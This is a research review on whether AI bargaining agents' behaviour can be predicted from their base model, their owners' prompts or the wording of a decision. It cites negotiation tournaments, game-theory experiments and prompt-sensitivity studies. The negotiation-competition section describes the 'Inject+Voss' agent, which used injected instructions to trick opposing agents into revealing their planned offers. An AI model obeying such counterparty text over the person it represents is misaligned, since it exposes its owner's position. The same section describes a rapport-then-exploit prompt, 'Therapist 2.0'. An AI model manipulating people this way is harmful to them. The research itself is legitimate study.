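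A model's rank can also change completely from one game to another. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine model variants divide a set of items that each side valued differently. o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit, while a rigid, tough strategy exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. A buyer who had seen only one of these two studies would have misjudged how o3-mini would perform in the other.

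General capability may be a better guide for a model that nobody has tested in bargaining. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) compared more than 30 models in over 5,000 games about allocating items, agreeing on a treaty and funding public projects. It measured capability by rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. More capable models created more combined value for both sides, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help it.

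Here too, the effect of a capability gap depends on the game. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* describes the treaty game as the one least disrupted by such gaps. A 2026 Princeton thesis with the same title instead lists its diplomatic game among the two with the strongest signs of exploitation, measured against what theory treats as a fair division. Ríos and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks but performed very differently in the study's negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that in simulated supply-chain bargaining, a model's provider was a more reliable predictor of who would gain than its capability rank.

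### Opening offers

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it. It matters to the buyer in the car sale because she can choose her opening bid. Ríos and colleagues measured it in 100 games in which each model played both sides, with sellers' costs between 20 and 40 and buyers' values between 60 and 80. They rescaled the opening and final prices so that the seller's cost was 0 and the buyer's value was 1. The correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it stayed high at other temperatures.

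Part of this correlation arises because the opening and final positions are calculated from the same cost and value. Suppose two sales both open at 50 and close at 45. In the first, the cost is 20 and the buyer's value is 60, so the opening position is 0.75 and the final one is 0.625. In the second, the cost is 40 and the value is 80, so the positions are 0.25 and 0.125. Both positions are lower in the second sale, even though the prices are the same. This matters because the sellers often opened at the same few prices, favouring 50 and other multiples of five whatever their costs. That habit also helps predict an agent's first offer.

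Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, provide evidence without this flaw. They had copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty, and randomly varied how much each side cared about each term. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price, but it closely followed the first price either side proposed.

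The agents' interests had little influence in other ways too. When the researchers told the seller's agent what the buyer wanted, the agent understood this and then gave the buyer much of it. The buyer's score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seller's fell by 0.044. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers did not get a higher price in return.

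Cosentino and colleagues repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Its sellers were just as accommodating as Qwen's, but its buyers tended to give sellers what they wanted, while Qwen's buyers held it back. A counterparty would have gained little from knowing which of the two models a seller's agent ran on, because both had the same weakness, but more from knowing which one a buyer's agent ran on.

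Neither study set the opening price at random, so neither proves that a lower first bid would have led to a lower final price. The GLEE experiments with people give a reason to doubt that it would. When a model made the first offer to a human, the correlation between that offer and the model's final payoff was 0.63. When a human made the first offer to a model, the correlation was only 0.18. Those models are old, but a human who opened low against them could expect little effect on the final price.

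Models also differ in how they open negotiations. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to close, which brought it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. As a buyer, a cautious model that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. But if models differ mainly in how they open and concede, the buyer in the car sale has already learned from the messages so far much of what she could have learned from the model's name.

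### Why a common prompt flatters the model

These experiments show that models have different default ways of bargaining. They also overstate how much the model would matter in a market, because the model accounts for a larger share of the variance when the prompt never changes. They cannot show whether a model that concedes quickly by default would still do so after its owner tells it to hold out for $18,800.

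Even the defaults depend on the experimenters' wording. Cosentino and colleagues told both sides in their prompt that "Making a deal is important!" and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers, which could explain some of the sellers' generosity. According to *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models with identical instructions also bargained differently in different languages, and negotiations took much longer in Punjabi than in English. A profile that a buyer compiled in English may therefore be wrong for a sale in another language.

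Differences in averages are also weak predictors of a single deal. The confidence intervals in TERMS-Bench imply that a model's share of the surplus has a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points from one negotiation to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 66% and GPT-5.5 61%. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, Claude Opus 4.7 would get the larger share in only about 56% of comparisons between one randomly chosen negotiation by each model. For the much bigger gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the figure is about 69%.

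This calculation favors the model's name as a predictor, because every agent had the same prompt and a temperature of 0 removed most of the randomness in the models' replies. It also concerns the final division of the surplus, which is easier to predict from general tendencies than whether an agent will accept a particular offer in the fourth round.

### Whether a profile carries over to the next version

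Developers replace their models every few months, so a bargaining profile is more useful if it also fits the next version. Few studies directly test whether a profile carries over, but two of the comparisons include successive versions of the same model. The TERMS-Bench figures below are average shares of the surplus. The GLEE figures are sellers' gains in the price game, in points relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash.

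| Versions | Study | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | TERMS-Bench | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | TERMS-Bench | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | GLEE | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash | GLEE | 0 | 3.5 |

In that column of the GLEE results, the two Claude Sonnet models were nearly the same, while the Gemini Flash models were almost as far apart as any two models. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 16 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by only 5. Someone who relied on the older results would have correctly predicted which of the newer models did better, but would have expected a lead about three times too large.

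Two models from the same family can differ more than two models from different families. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 was larger than its gap behind Claude Opus 4.7. A buyer who knows that the seller's agent runs on a GPT model, but not which version, may therefore know less than one who has narrowed it down to two specific models from rival companies.

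## Experiments that give one model different people's instructions

Two large studies run every agent on the same model and let many people write the instructions, so any consistent difference between the agents must come from what those people wrote.

### One car, hundreds of playbooks

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write prompts for AI agents that would negotiate over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A sale at any price in between created a $4,000 surplus, and a failed negotiation left both sides with none of it. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent.

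All the participants had the same goal, because their bonus was the average surplus that their agents won in the two roles, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents always split the $4,000 evenly earned $2. The prompts therefore differed only because people had different ideas about how to reach that goal, or different skill in explaining them to a model. In a real market, goals can also differ, since one seller may want a quick sale and another the highest possible price.

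The researchers asked participants for a "strategic playbook" that would work in various situations. Participants could test their drafts in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and they saw examples of good and bad prompts. According to *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk of the same title by Imas, the bad examples set strict limits such as a minimum price, while the good ones described a strategy and overall goals in detail.

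Each agent then negotiated with many opponents. For comparison, other people negotiated the same sale with each other in real time. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, summarized the study in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. The summary reports that 299 people wrote prompts and 304 negotiated for themselves, with up to 12 rounds in each negotiation.

Although the agents had the same model and the same goal, the prices they agreed on varied at least as much as those of the human pairs. eLLMo reports a variance 16.5% higher, which makes the standard deviation about 8% higher. Social norms seem to be part of the reason. In eLLMo, about 35% of the deals between people split the surplus evenly, compared with about 14% of the deals between agents. In Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*, a podcast interview, Imas explains that people often agree to split the difference and that agents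 don't, although some participants told their agents to finish at 50/50 and those agents did.

Predictions of the agents' results based on their owners' bargaining could also be wrong. When people negotiated for themselves, women did worse than men as sellers. According to eLLMo, agents instructed by women did better as sellers than agents instructed by men. The agents had no information about their owners' gender, so the difference must have come from the prompts.

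### What the percentages measure

Bronevetsky reports that the identity of a prompt's writer explains 73% of the variation in outcomes. The prompt's text explains 63%, and the writer's measured traits, such as demographics, negotiating experience and behaviour in economic games, explain 17%. The figures add up to more than 100% because they describe largely the same differences in three ways.

The 73% comes from a statistical model that estimates how much each author's agent adds to or takes from the average result, whoever the opponent is. Suppose that two sellers' agents each negotiate with two buyers' agents and reach these prices:

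| | Buyer's agent C | Buyer's agent D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent A | $20,600 | $20,400 | $20,500 |
| Seller's agent B | $20,400 | $18,600 | $19,500 |
| Average | $20,500 | $19,500 | $20,000 |

Agent A sells for $500 more than the average and agent B for $500 less, while agent C pays $500 more than the average and agent D $500 less. Adding these differences to the average gives a predicted price of $21,000 when A sells to C, $19,000 when B sells to D, and $20,000 for the other two pairs. Each prediction is wrong by $400. Who wrote the agents' instructions then accounts for 76% of the variance in price, split equally between sellers and buyers, and the other 24% is unexplained.

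In the real experiment, 27% is left over. Some of this may come from how two particular prompts interact rather than from sampling, for example when two stubborn agents meet and neither gives way.

The researchers represented the text of each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. An author's prompt and traits stay the same from one negotiation to the next, so in this kind of statistical model they can't explain more than the author's identity does. The text captured 63 of the 73 percentage points explained by identity, and the traits only 17. A buyer would therefore learn nearly as much from reading a seller's prompt as from watching that seller's agent in many earlier negotiations, and far more than from knowing the seller's age, gender and bargaining experience. The 63% may be somewhat too high for a prompt by a new author, because an embedding usually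 contains hundreds of numbers, and with only about 300 authors some of the fit could be due to chance.

Imas and colleagues also found large differences in what they call "machine fluency", the skill of instructing an agent to pursue one's goal. eLLMo attributes all of the 83% that the measured traits leave unexplained to this skill. But 27 of those 83 points don't depend on either author's identity alone, so skill and all other unmeasured differences between authors can account for at most 56 points.

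The 73% also covers both sides of the negotiation, and a buyer already knows what her own agent's prompt says. If the two sides contribute equally, each side's prompt accounts for 36.5 points. The seller's prompt then accounts for 57% of the 63.5 points that the buyer can't explain from her own. To use this, she would need to see the seller's prompt or a record of the seller's agent's past deals, and the model's name doesn't provide either.

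### What the result implies about the model

All the agents in the main experiment ran on one model, so knowing the model explains none of the differences between them. Even a buyer who knew the model's average selling price for this car would predict the same price for every seller, and the R-squared of those predictions would be at most 0.

This follows from the design, so it can't show that models matter little. Similarly, instructions explained none of the differences in the experiments with a common prompt because every agent received the same ones. eLLMo concludes that the author of a prompt matters more than the model that runs it, but its experiment used only one model and so can't compare their effects. The experiment does show that agents running the same model can vary widely in their choices, even when every owner wants the same thing and faces the same alternatives.

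Imas and colleagues checked whether better models changed the results and found "not much of a difference". Bronevetsky likewise notes that changing the model did not substantially change the outcomes. This is some evidence that the spread isn't peculiar to one model, but weaker evidence that a seller's choice of model doesn't matter. If both sides switch to a tougher model, the buyers' extra toughness can cancel out the sellers' and leave the average price unchanged. Overall results could also stay the same while some prompts that worked well on the old model worked badly on the new one, and vice versa. When Zhang and colleagues had different models face the same program in TERMS-Bench, the models' shares of the surplus differed clearly.

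The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) claims, more cautiously, that who designs an agent matters "as much as, and often more than, shared information or code".

### The negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger tournament with 278 participants from more than 40 countries. Every agent ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, at a low temperature of 0.2. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over the price of a used chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job. In each exercise, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

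Each participant had to write one prompt that would work in any role. The researchers placed it at the end of a system prompt, after the agent's role and the details of the negotiation. The system prompt began by telling the model to "pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation" and to take all its behaviour from the advice it received. In pilot tests, agents followed participants' strategies much more closely with this opening than without it. The researchers also chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed complex prompts well at low temperatures. These choices made prompts easier to compare, but they also weakened the habits that a buyer could have predicted from the model.

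The table shows how much the agents differed. Each figure is based on an agent's average over hundreds of negotiations, so luck affects it only slightly. A failed price negotiation counted as $0 and a failed contract negotiation as 500 points.

| Measure | Lowest agent | Average | Highest agent | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table: negotiations that ended in a deal | 9% | 75% | 96% | 15 points |
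| Chair: negotiations that ended in a deal | 40% | 68% | 86% | 9 points |
| Chair: value claimed | $9.80 | $27.64 | $49.13 | $4.59 |
| Rental contract: points earned | 1,378 | 1,900 | 2,460 | 208 |
| Job contract: points earned | 1,258 | 1,634 | 1,882 | 93 |

The best agent in the chair sale claimed five times as much as the worst, but most agents were much closer together. If their results roughly follow a bell curve, about two-thirds claimed between $23 and $32. The extremes show how much a prompt can change this model's results, but the standard deviations are a better guide to the effect of a typical participant's prompt.

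Single negotiations were also hard to predict. In the chair sale, 68% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the variance of this yes-or-no outcome was 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.218. The agents' deal rates had a standard deviation of 0.09, which gives a variance of about 0.008, or 4% of the total. Counting the agents on both sides raises this to about 7%. For the table sale, the same calculation gives 12% for one side and 24% for both. The rest of the variance came from sampling, from differences between an agent's behaviour as buyer and as seller, and from how particular prompts combined.

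These shares are far below the 73% in the used-car experiment, but Imas and colleagues measured how the surplus was divided, while this calculation concerns whether there was a deal. Their participants also wrote separate instructions for buying and selling one particular car, so their prompts could differ in more ways that affected the price.

### Warmth, dominance and the winning prompts

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertively pursuing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and those ratings mostly agreed with GPT-4.5's.

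Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, but in negotiations that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents claimed more in the price negotiations, and their advantage was clearest when a deal went through. Their conversations were also longer and ended in deadlock more often. A counterparty who knew an agent had a warm prompt could therefore expect it to reach a deal more often and to settle for somewhat less when it did.

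Participants chose their own style, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that adding warmth to a given prompt would improve its results. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also warns in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves. A car seller who must sell by Friday may be in that position.

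MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the prompts, including two given to agents with the same base model, GPT-4o-mini. "The Art of the Deal" instructed its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" instructed its agent to behave as a therapist and build rapport, then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. This agent did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

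The overall winner, "NegoMate", had its agent prepare for every negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Besides money, the competition's scoring counted the joint value of a deal, how counterparts rated the experience and the number of messages an agent needed. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", was among the best at claiming value because it tricked opposing agents into revealing the offers they were prepared to make. However, its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for the experience, which hurt its overall ranking.

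This trick got agents with very different prompts to give away their plans, probably because their base model tended to obey anything that looked like an instruction. Someone who knew that a seller's agent ran on GPT-4o-mini could have guessed that it had this weakness without knowing its bargaining style. But the seller could have added a warning to the prompt, and the trick might not work on a newer model.

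Style, by contrast, is easy for an owner to change. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that AI agents can take on combinations of warmth and dominance that few people can sustain, and that they keep them up even when the other side is hostile. In TERMS-Bench, models likewise kept the same bargaining style against six kinds of opponent. A buyer might therefore learn an agent's style from its first few messages and expect it to last through the negotiation.

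A prediction based on one round of the competition may not hold in the next. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their agents had performed and could revise their prompts. Among the 157 participants who entered both rounds, the average prompt became less warm and more dominant. A buyer who relied on the preliminary round would therefore have expected friendlier agents than she met in the final, even though the base model had not changed.

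### Would ordinary owners' instructions differ as much?

Both studies asked people to write strategies, which most owners of an AI agent may never do. Someone selling a car might type "sell my Camry for at least $18,800" and leave the rest to the agent. The used-car experiment used a prompt like this as an example of what not to write. If most sellers wrote such prompts, their agents would have different price limits but would otherwise bargain in the model's default way, so a buyer could learn more from knowing the model.

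The participants in the competition were also unusual. About 31% reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience, only 4% said they had never used AI, and the organisers offered prizes for the best agents. They had more ideas about strategy to put into a prompt than a typical car seller would. The system prompt also opened with an instruction to forget everything the model knew about negotiation, which made it follow the participants' ideas closely. A consumer product would have little reason to include that instruction.

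Practice, by contrast, may have narrowed the differences between agents. Their deal rates varied less in the final than in the preliminary round, when participants had received less feedback. The task and some of the participants had also changed, so the feedback may not be the reason. But if people do learn to avoid the worst prompts, agents whose owners never test them could differ more than these agents did, at least in how often they fail to reach a deal.

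Products can also collect instructions without asking people to write a strategy. In Project Deal, Anthropic interviewed participants instead, and their instructions appeared to matter less there.

A supplier could go further and give every customer's agent the same tested bargaining prompt, with blanks for the item and the price limit. Those customers' agents would then mostly use the same strategy. The buyer would still need to know more than the base model, because two suppliers could write different prompts for the same model, but knowing the supplier would help her a lot. If the service were open to the public, she could sign up as a seller, enter a similar car and negotiate with her own copy of the agent. That copy would use the same prompt and model as the real seller's agent, so she would only have to guess the seller's private details.

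Andrey Fradkin, who interviewed Imas for Empiricrafting, raises a similar objection. He expects people's personal assistants to hand negotiations to specialist bargaining agents, whose behaviour would depend much less on how their owners phrase a request. Imas agrees that designers could avoid much of the spread this way. He calls the experiment an "existence proof" that differences between people can carry over to their agents, and says it wasn't a forecast of how much agents will vary in the real economy. Bronevetsky also expects the spread to shrink if developers train agents specifically to negotiate, because those agents would respond more to the main points of an instruction and less to its phrasing.

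According to the same notes, the spread could become much larger if owners wanted very different things. Imas and colleagues deliberately removed this source of variation by giving everyone the same alternatives and goal. Real car sellers have different minimum prices, deadlines and attitudes to risk, and even a supplier's standard prompt has to include these.

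## Experiments that reword or reframe the same decision

Even a buyer who correctly guesses what the seller told her agent won't know the exact words. The seller may have typed "Don't go below $18,800", while the buyer's simulation uses "Your minimum price is $18,800". The simulation is useful only if both sentences lead the model to much the same choices. Researchers test this by giving a model several versions of one decision with the same options and payoffs. Some versions change only the wording or layout, while others change the story, which can give the model new reasons to choose one option.

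### Sharing ten dollars

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides alone how much to give to another. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models $10 to divide. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction by hand and ran each one ten times. They also varied the system prompt, the amount and the currency, one at a time.

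Most models usually split the money evenly, whereas people in such experiments give away about 28% on average. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 hardly departed from an even split, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and, to some extent, Mixtral were erratic. Grok, Gemini and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money, and Qwen 2.5 kept the larger share more often than the other models did. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin".

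Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect on any model except Mixtral. A long system prompt from DeepSeek's product made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama more generous. This seems to conflict with the researchers' description of DeepSeek as stable in every setting. They show the spreads only in plots, without giving the numbers.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of wording from chance. Each plot combines ten wordings with ten repeats at a temperature of 1, so an erratic model might have varied nearly as much with a single wording. Each model also extracted the final split from its own free-text answer, and any mistakes in doing so would widen the spread. Still, the results suggest that knowing the model can help someone judge how far to trust a simulation. A buyer who had to guess a prompt's wording would have predicted Claude 3 Haiku's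 split well but Gemini's badly.

### One persona in three layouts

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of this game. Each copy earned 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0.

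Each copy had a persona, a short description of the character it should play, in this case a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table. In separate tests they kept the paragraph and changed how they described the game or laid out the history of earlier rounds. One description contrasted cooperating fairly with exploiting the other person, and another presented cooperation as safe but vulnerable. The results table shows the largest gap in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

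| Model | Layout of the persona | Description of the game | Layout of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when their persona was a paragraph and 23.0% of the time when it was a bullet list. For three of the four models, the layout of the persona mattered far more than whether the prompt called defection exploitation. (Gemini's gaps in the last two columns could be due to chance, as could the two smallest gaps in the history column.)

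The paragraph and the list were worded differently. The paragraph opens with "You are a strategic participant" and mentions staying competitive in passing, while the list drops "You are" and makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate command. This change in emphasis, rather than the bullets, may have caused the effect. The cause matters little to a buyer, because a seller could write the same instruction either way.

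The 75-point gap overstates the error that a buyer should expect. Both copies received the same version of the persona, so a version that led to slightly more defection could set off a cycle of retaliation. Ye and colleagues also had the models play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the opponent's last move. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation with these programs by an average of 27 points. This test is closer to the buyer's situation, because her own agent's prompt stays the same when she misjudges the wording of the seller's prompt. DeepSeek's cooperation, however, changed less against a copy of itself than against the programs.

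The scoring may also have contributed. If the researchers' code could not parse a reply as a valid move after one retry, it counted the reply as a defection. A layout that produced more replies the code could not parse would make the model seem less cooperative.

### The same dilemma as different stories

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) turned a single round of the prisoner's dilemma into 6,000 stories. They varied the topic, whether the world was real or imaginary, and whether the characters were allies, enemies or neutral. A language model wrote 100 stories for each combination. In one story, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each decide how strict to be with borrowers. The stories describe the consequences in words, without numerical payoffs.

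GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44% of the time. Cooperation also varied by topic: Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 75% of the stories about 21st-century global politics but only 26% of those about sport. Some combinations of features had larger effects than any single feature would suggest. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 98% to 37% when the setting changed from the real world to an imaginary one.

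An agent can be consistent and still show some of these differences, since it has better reasons to cooperate with an ally than with an enemy. The car buyer also knows much of the story, because she is dealing with a stranger over a used car. She needs to know how well such facts predict a choice when she can't see the full text.

Robinson and Burden trained a predictor of each model's choices using each story's topic, the kind of world it was set in, the relationship between the characters and the order of the options. It was right 74% of the time for Llama, 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70% for GPT-4o, with AUCs of 0.83, 0.79 and 0.78. Always guessing each model's more common choice would have been right about 52%, 55% and 59% of the time. A predictor that used the whole text of each story did only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.89 for Llama. Someone who has seen thousands of a model's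 choices can therefore predict its choices moderately well from a rough description of the situation, at least when every story has the same underlying game.

Swapping the labels of the two options, so that cooperating became "B" instead of "A", changed the choice in 15% of stories for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. Each version ran once, so chance may explain some of these changes. But chance would not explain why cooperation usually fell when it was the second option.

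How much the base model matters also depends on the story. In stories about allies in 21st-century politics, all three models made the same choice 88% of the time, so knowing which model was playing added little. In the same kind of story set in 20th-century politics, all three agreed only 43% of the time.

A model's choices in a test with no story can be a poor guide to its choices in a realistic situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs, and on average they defected about 91% of the time. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories also made models more self-interested. A buyer who tests a model with only a table of payoffs may therefore expect it to be more self-interested than it will be in use.

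Rewording changed choices less in other models and games. In a public goods game, each player can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone or keep the money and still share in the benefits. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold this game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its money in the original version and 94.0% in the new one. With OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of free riders fell from 69% to 46%, but it remained much less cooperative than Llama. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested equivalent contracts in different businesses, including hotel cleaning and AI hosting. Models in the supplier's role still made poor decisions about which contracts to accept and often broke their agreements. In both experiments, a test in one setting would have predicted the general pattern in another, but not always the exact rate.

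### Different numbers and languages

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should not change the choices of anyone who cares only about the expected payoff. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether this holds for five models. The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties to be minimised. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran the game in five languages. They also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Each model played against itself, for a total of 10,000 games across all models.

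The middle columns show each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often the model cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one. "Small penalties" are the two scales at which no penalty was above 1.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, small penalties | Persona effect, larger penalties |
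|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok 4.20 changed from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, although its incentives stayed the same. Unreadable replies can't explain this, because the researchers asked again up to twice and allowed at most 2% of replies to fail in any run. Claude's average was much steadier, but its response to the persona was not. When penalties were small, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish.

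Models could produce this strange result simply by mistaking penalties for rewards. Two defectors received a penalty of 6 each, and two cooperators 2 each. A lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator 10. If these were rewards, the option that the researchers count as cooperation would be the selfish one, since it gives 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. The researchers' checks show that their program scored the moves correctly, but not that the models understood the dilemma. Han and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including how models represent fractions and differences in their training, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

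Something similar could happen in the car sale if the supplier's code gives prices in thousands, as "19.5", and the buyer's simulation uses "19,500". The effect could be much larger or smaller than in a prisoner's dilemma, but the buyer can't see which format the code uses.

Within each model, the effect of scale was also about twice as large in some languages as in others, and the language with the most cooperation differed from model to model. Translation may be partly responsible, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told players to maximise a reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation in a public goods game collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English, but it ran each model only six to ten times. These results, and the earlier finding that models bargain differently in Punjabi and English, give a buyer good reason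 to simulate a sale in the language the agents will use.

### Loaded adjectives in bargaining

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, had agents with different personalities negotiate as buyer and seller over consumer products. They made agents disagreeable with adjectives from a standard personality test, telling them they were "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. Such words might affect a model because they sound hostile rather than because they describe a tough negotiator. The researchers therefore also tried a neutral paraphrase, which described the agent as direct, candid, independent-minded, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy.

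The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, out of 100 for each entry.

| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable, loaded words | Disagreeable, neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 71 | 1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 26 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

With the loaded adjectives, agents almost never reached a deal. With the neutral paraphrase they sometimes did, but still less than half as often as agents without a personality. Between 58% and 68% of the fall in deals remained when the hostile words were gone. (Another table in the paper puts Claude's normal rate at 40%, which would make the remaining share larger.)

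The paraphrase changes the meaning as well as the tone, so it is an imperfect control. A direct and candid negotiator need not be selfish or uncooperative, and the paraphrase drops the word "very", so some of the recovery in deals may come from asking for a milder personality. The experiment shows that an agent can bargain much harder without any hostile words in its prompt, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the hostile words add.

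The disagreeable agents still negotiated. GPT-4o agents with the loaded adjectives moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% for agents without a personality. When the researchers told GPT-4o agents to keep proposing but never accept, only 63% moved. So for GPT-4o, the adjectives mainly affected whether the agent finally accepted, which is what the buyer of the car most wants to predict.

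The loaded adjectives also made the models more alike. In bargaining, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek all reached deals at most 1% of the time. In a coding task that three agents worked on together, between 93% and 95% of each model's messages raised questions, suggestions or disagreements rather than accepting another agent's idea. With the neutral paraphrase, that share ranged from 44% for Grok-3 to 89% for DeepSeek. Knowing the base model was therefore more useful with the neutral paraphrase than with the loaded adjectives, where it would have added almost nothing to knowing the instructions.

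### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Much of the evidence that language models are sensitive to wording comes from tests with correct answers, and some of it reflects poor scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six such tests, using 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when it was scored only on the probabilities it gave to the listed answers. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers were right.

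Averages can hide changes to individual answers. People checked a sample of the answers and found that, for 73% of the questions, the 12 templates produced either all right or all wrong answers. For the other 27%, whether an answer was right depended on the template, even though the models generated their answers without random sampling. These changes matter to a buyer predicting a single decision, even if they cancel out over many.

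The same scoring error is less likely in an economic game, where a researcher usually only has to read "cooperate" or a price. But the rules for handling unreadable replies can still distort the results, and may have done so in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in whether a model answers correctly comes from how the prompt is written. They paraphrased test questions or added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or personas, then used the law of total variance to separate variation between questions from variation between versions of the same question.

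Differences between versions accounted for about half of the total for most of the open-weight models tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But these figures are upper limits on the effect of the prompt, because each version ran only once. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, however it is worded. Across ten versions it will typically get about eight right, and the calculation will count the two failures as an effect of wording even though they are due to chance. Separating the effect of wording from chance would require running each version several times.

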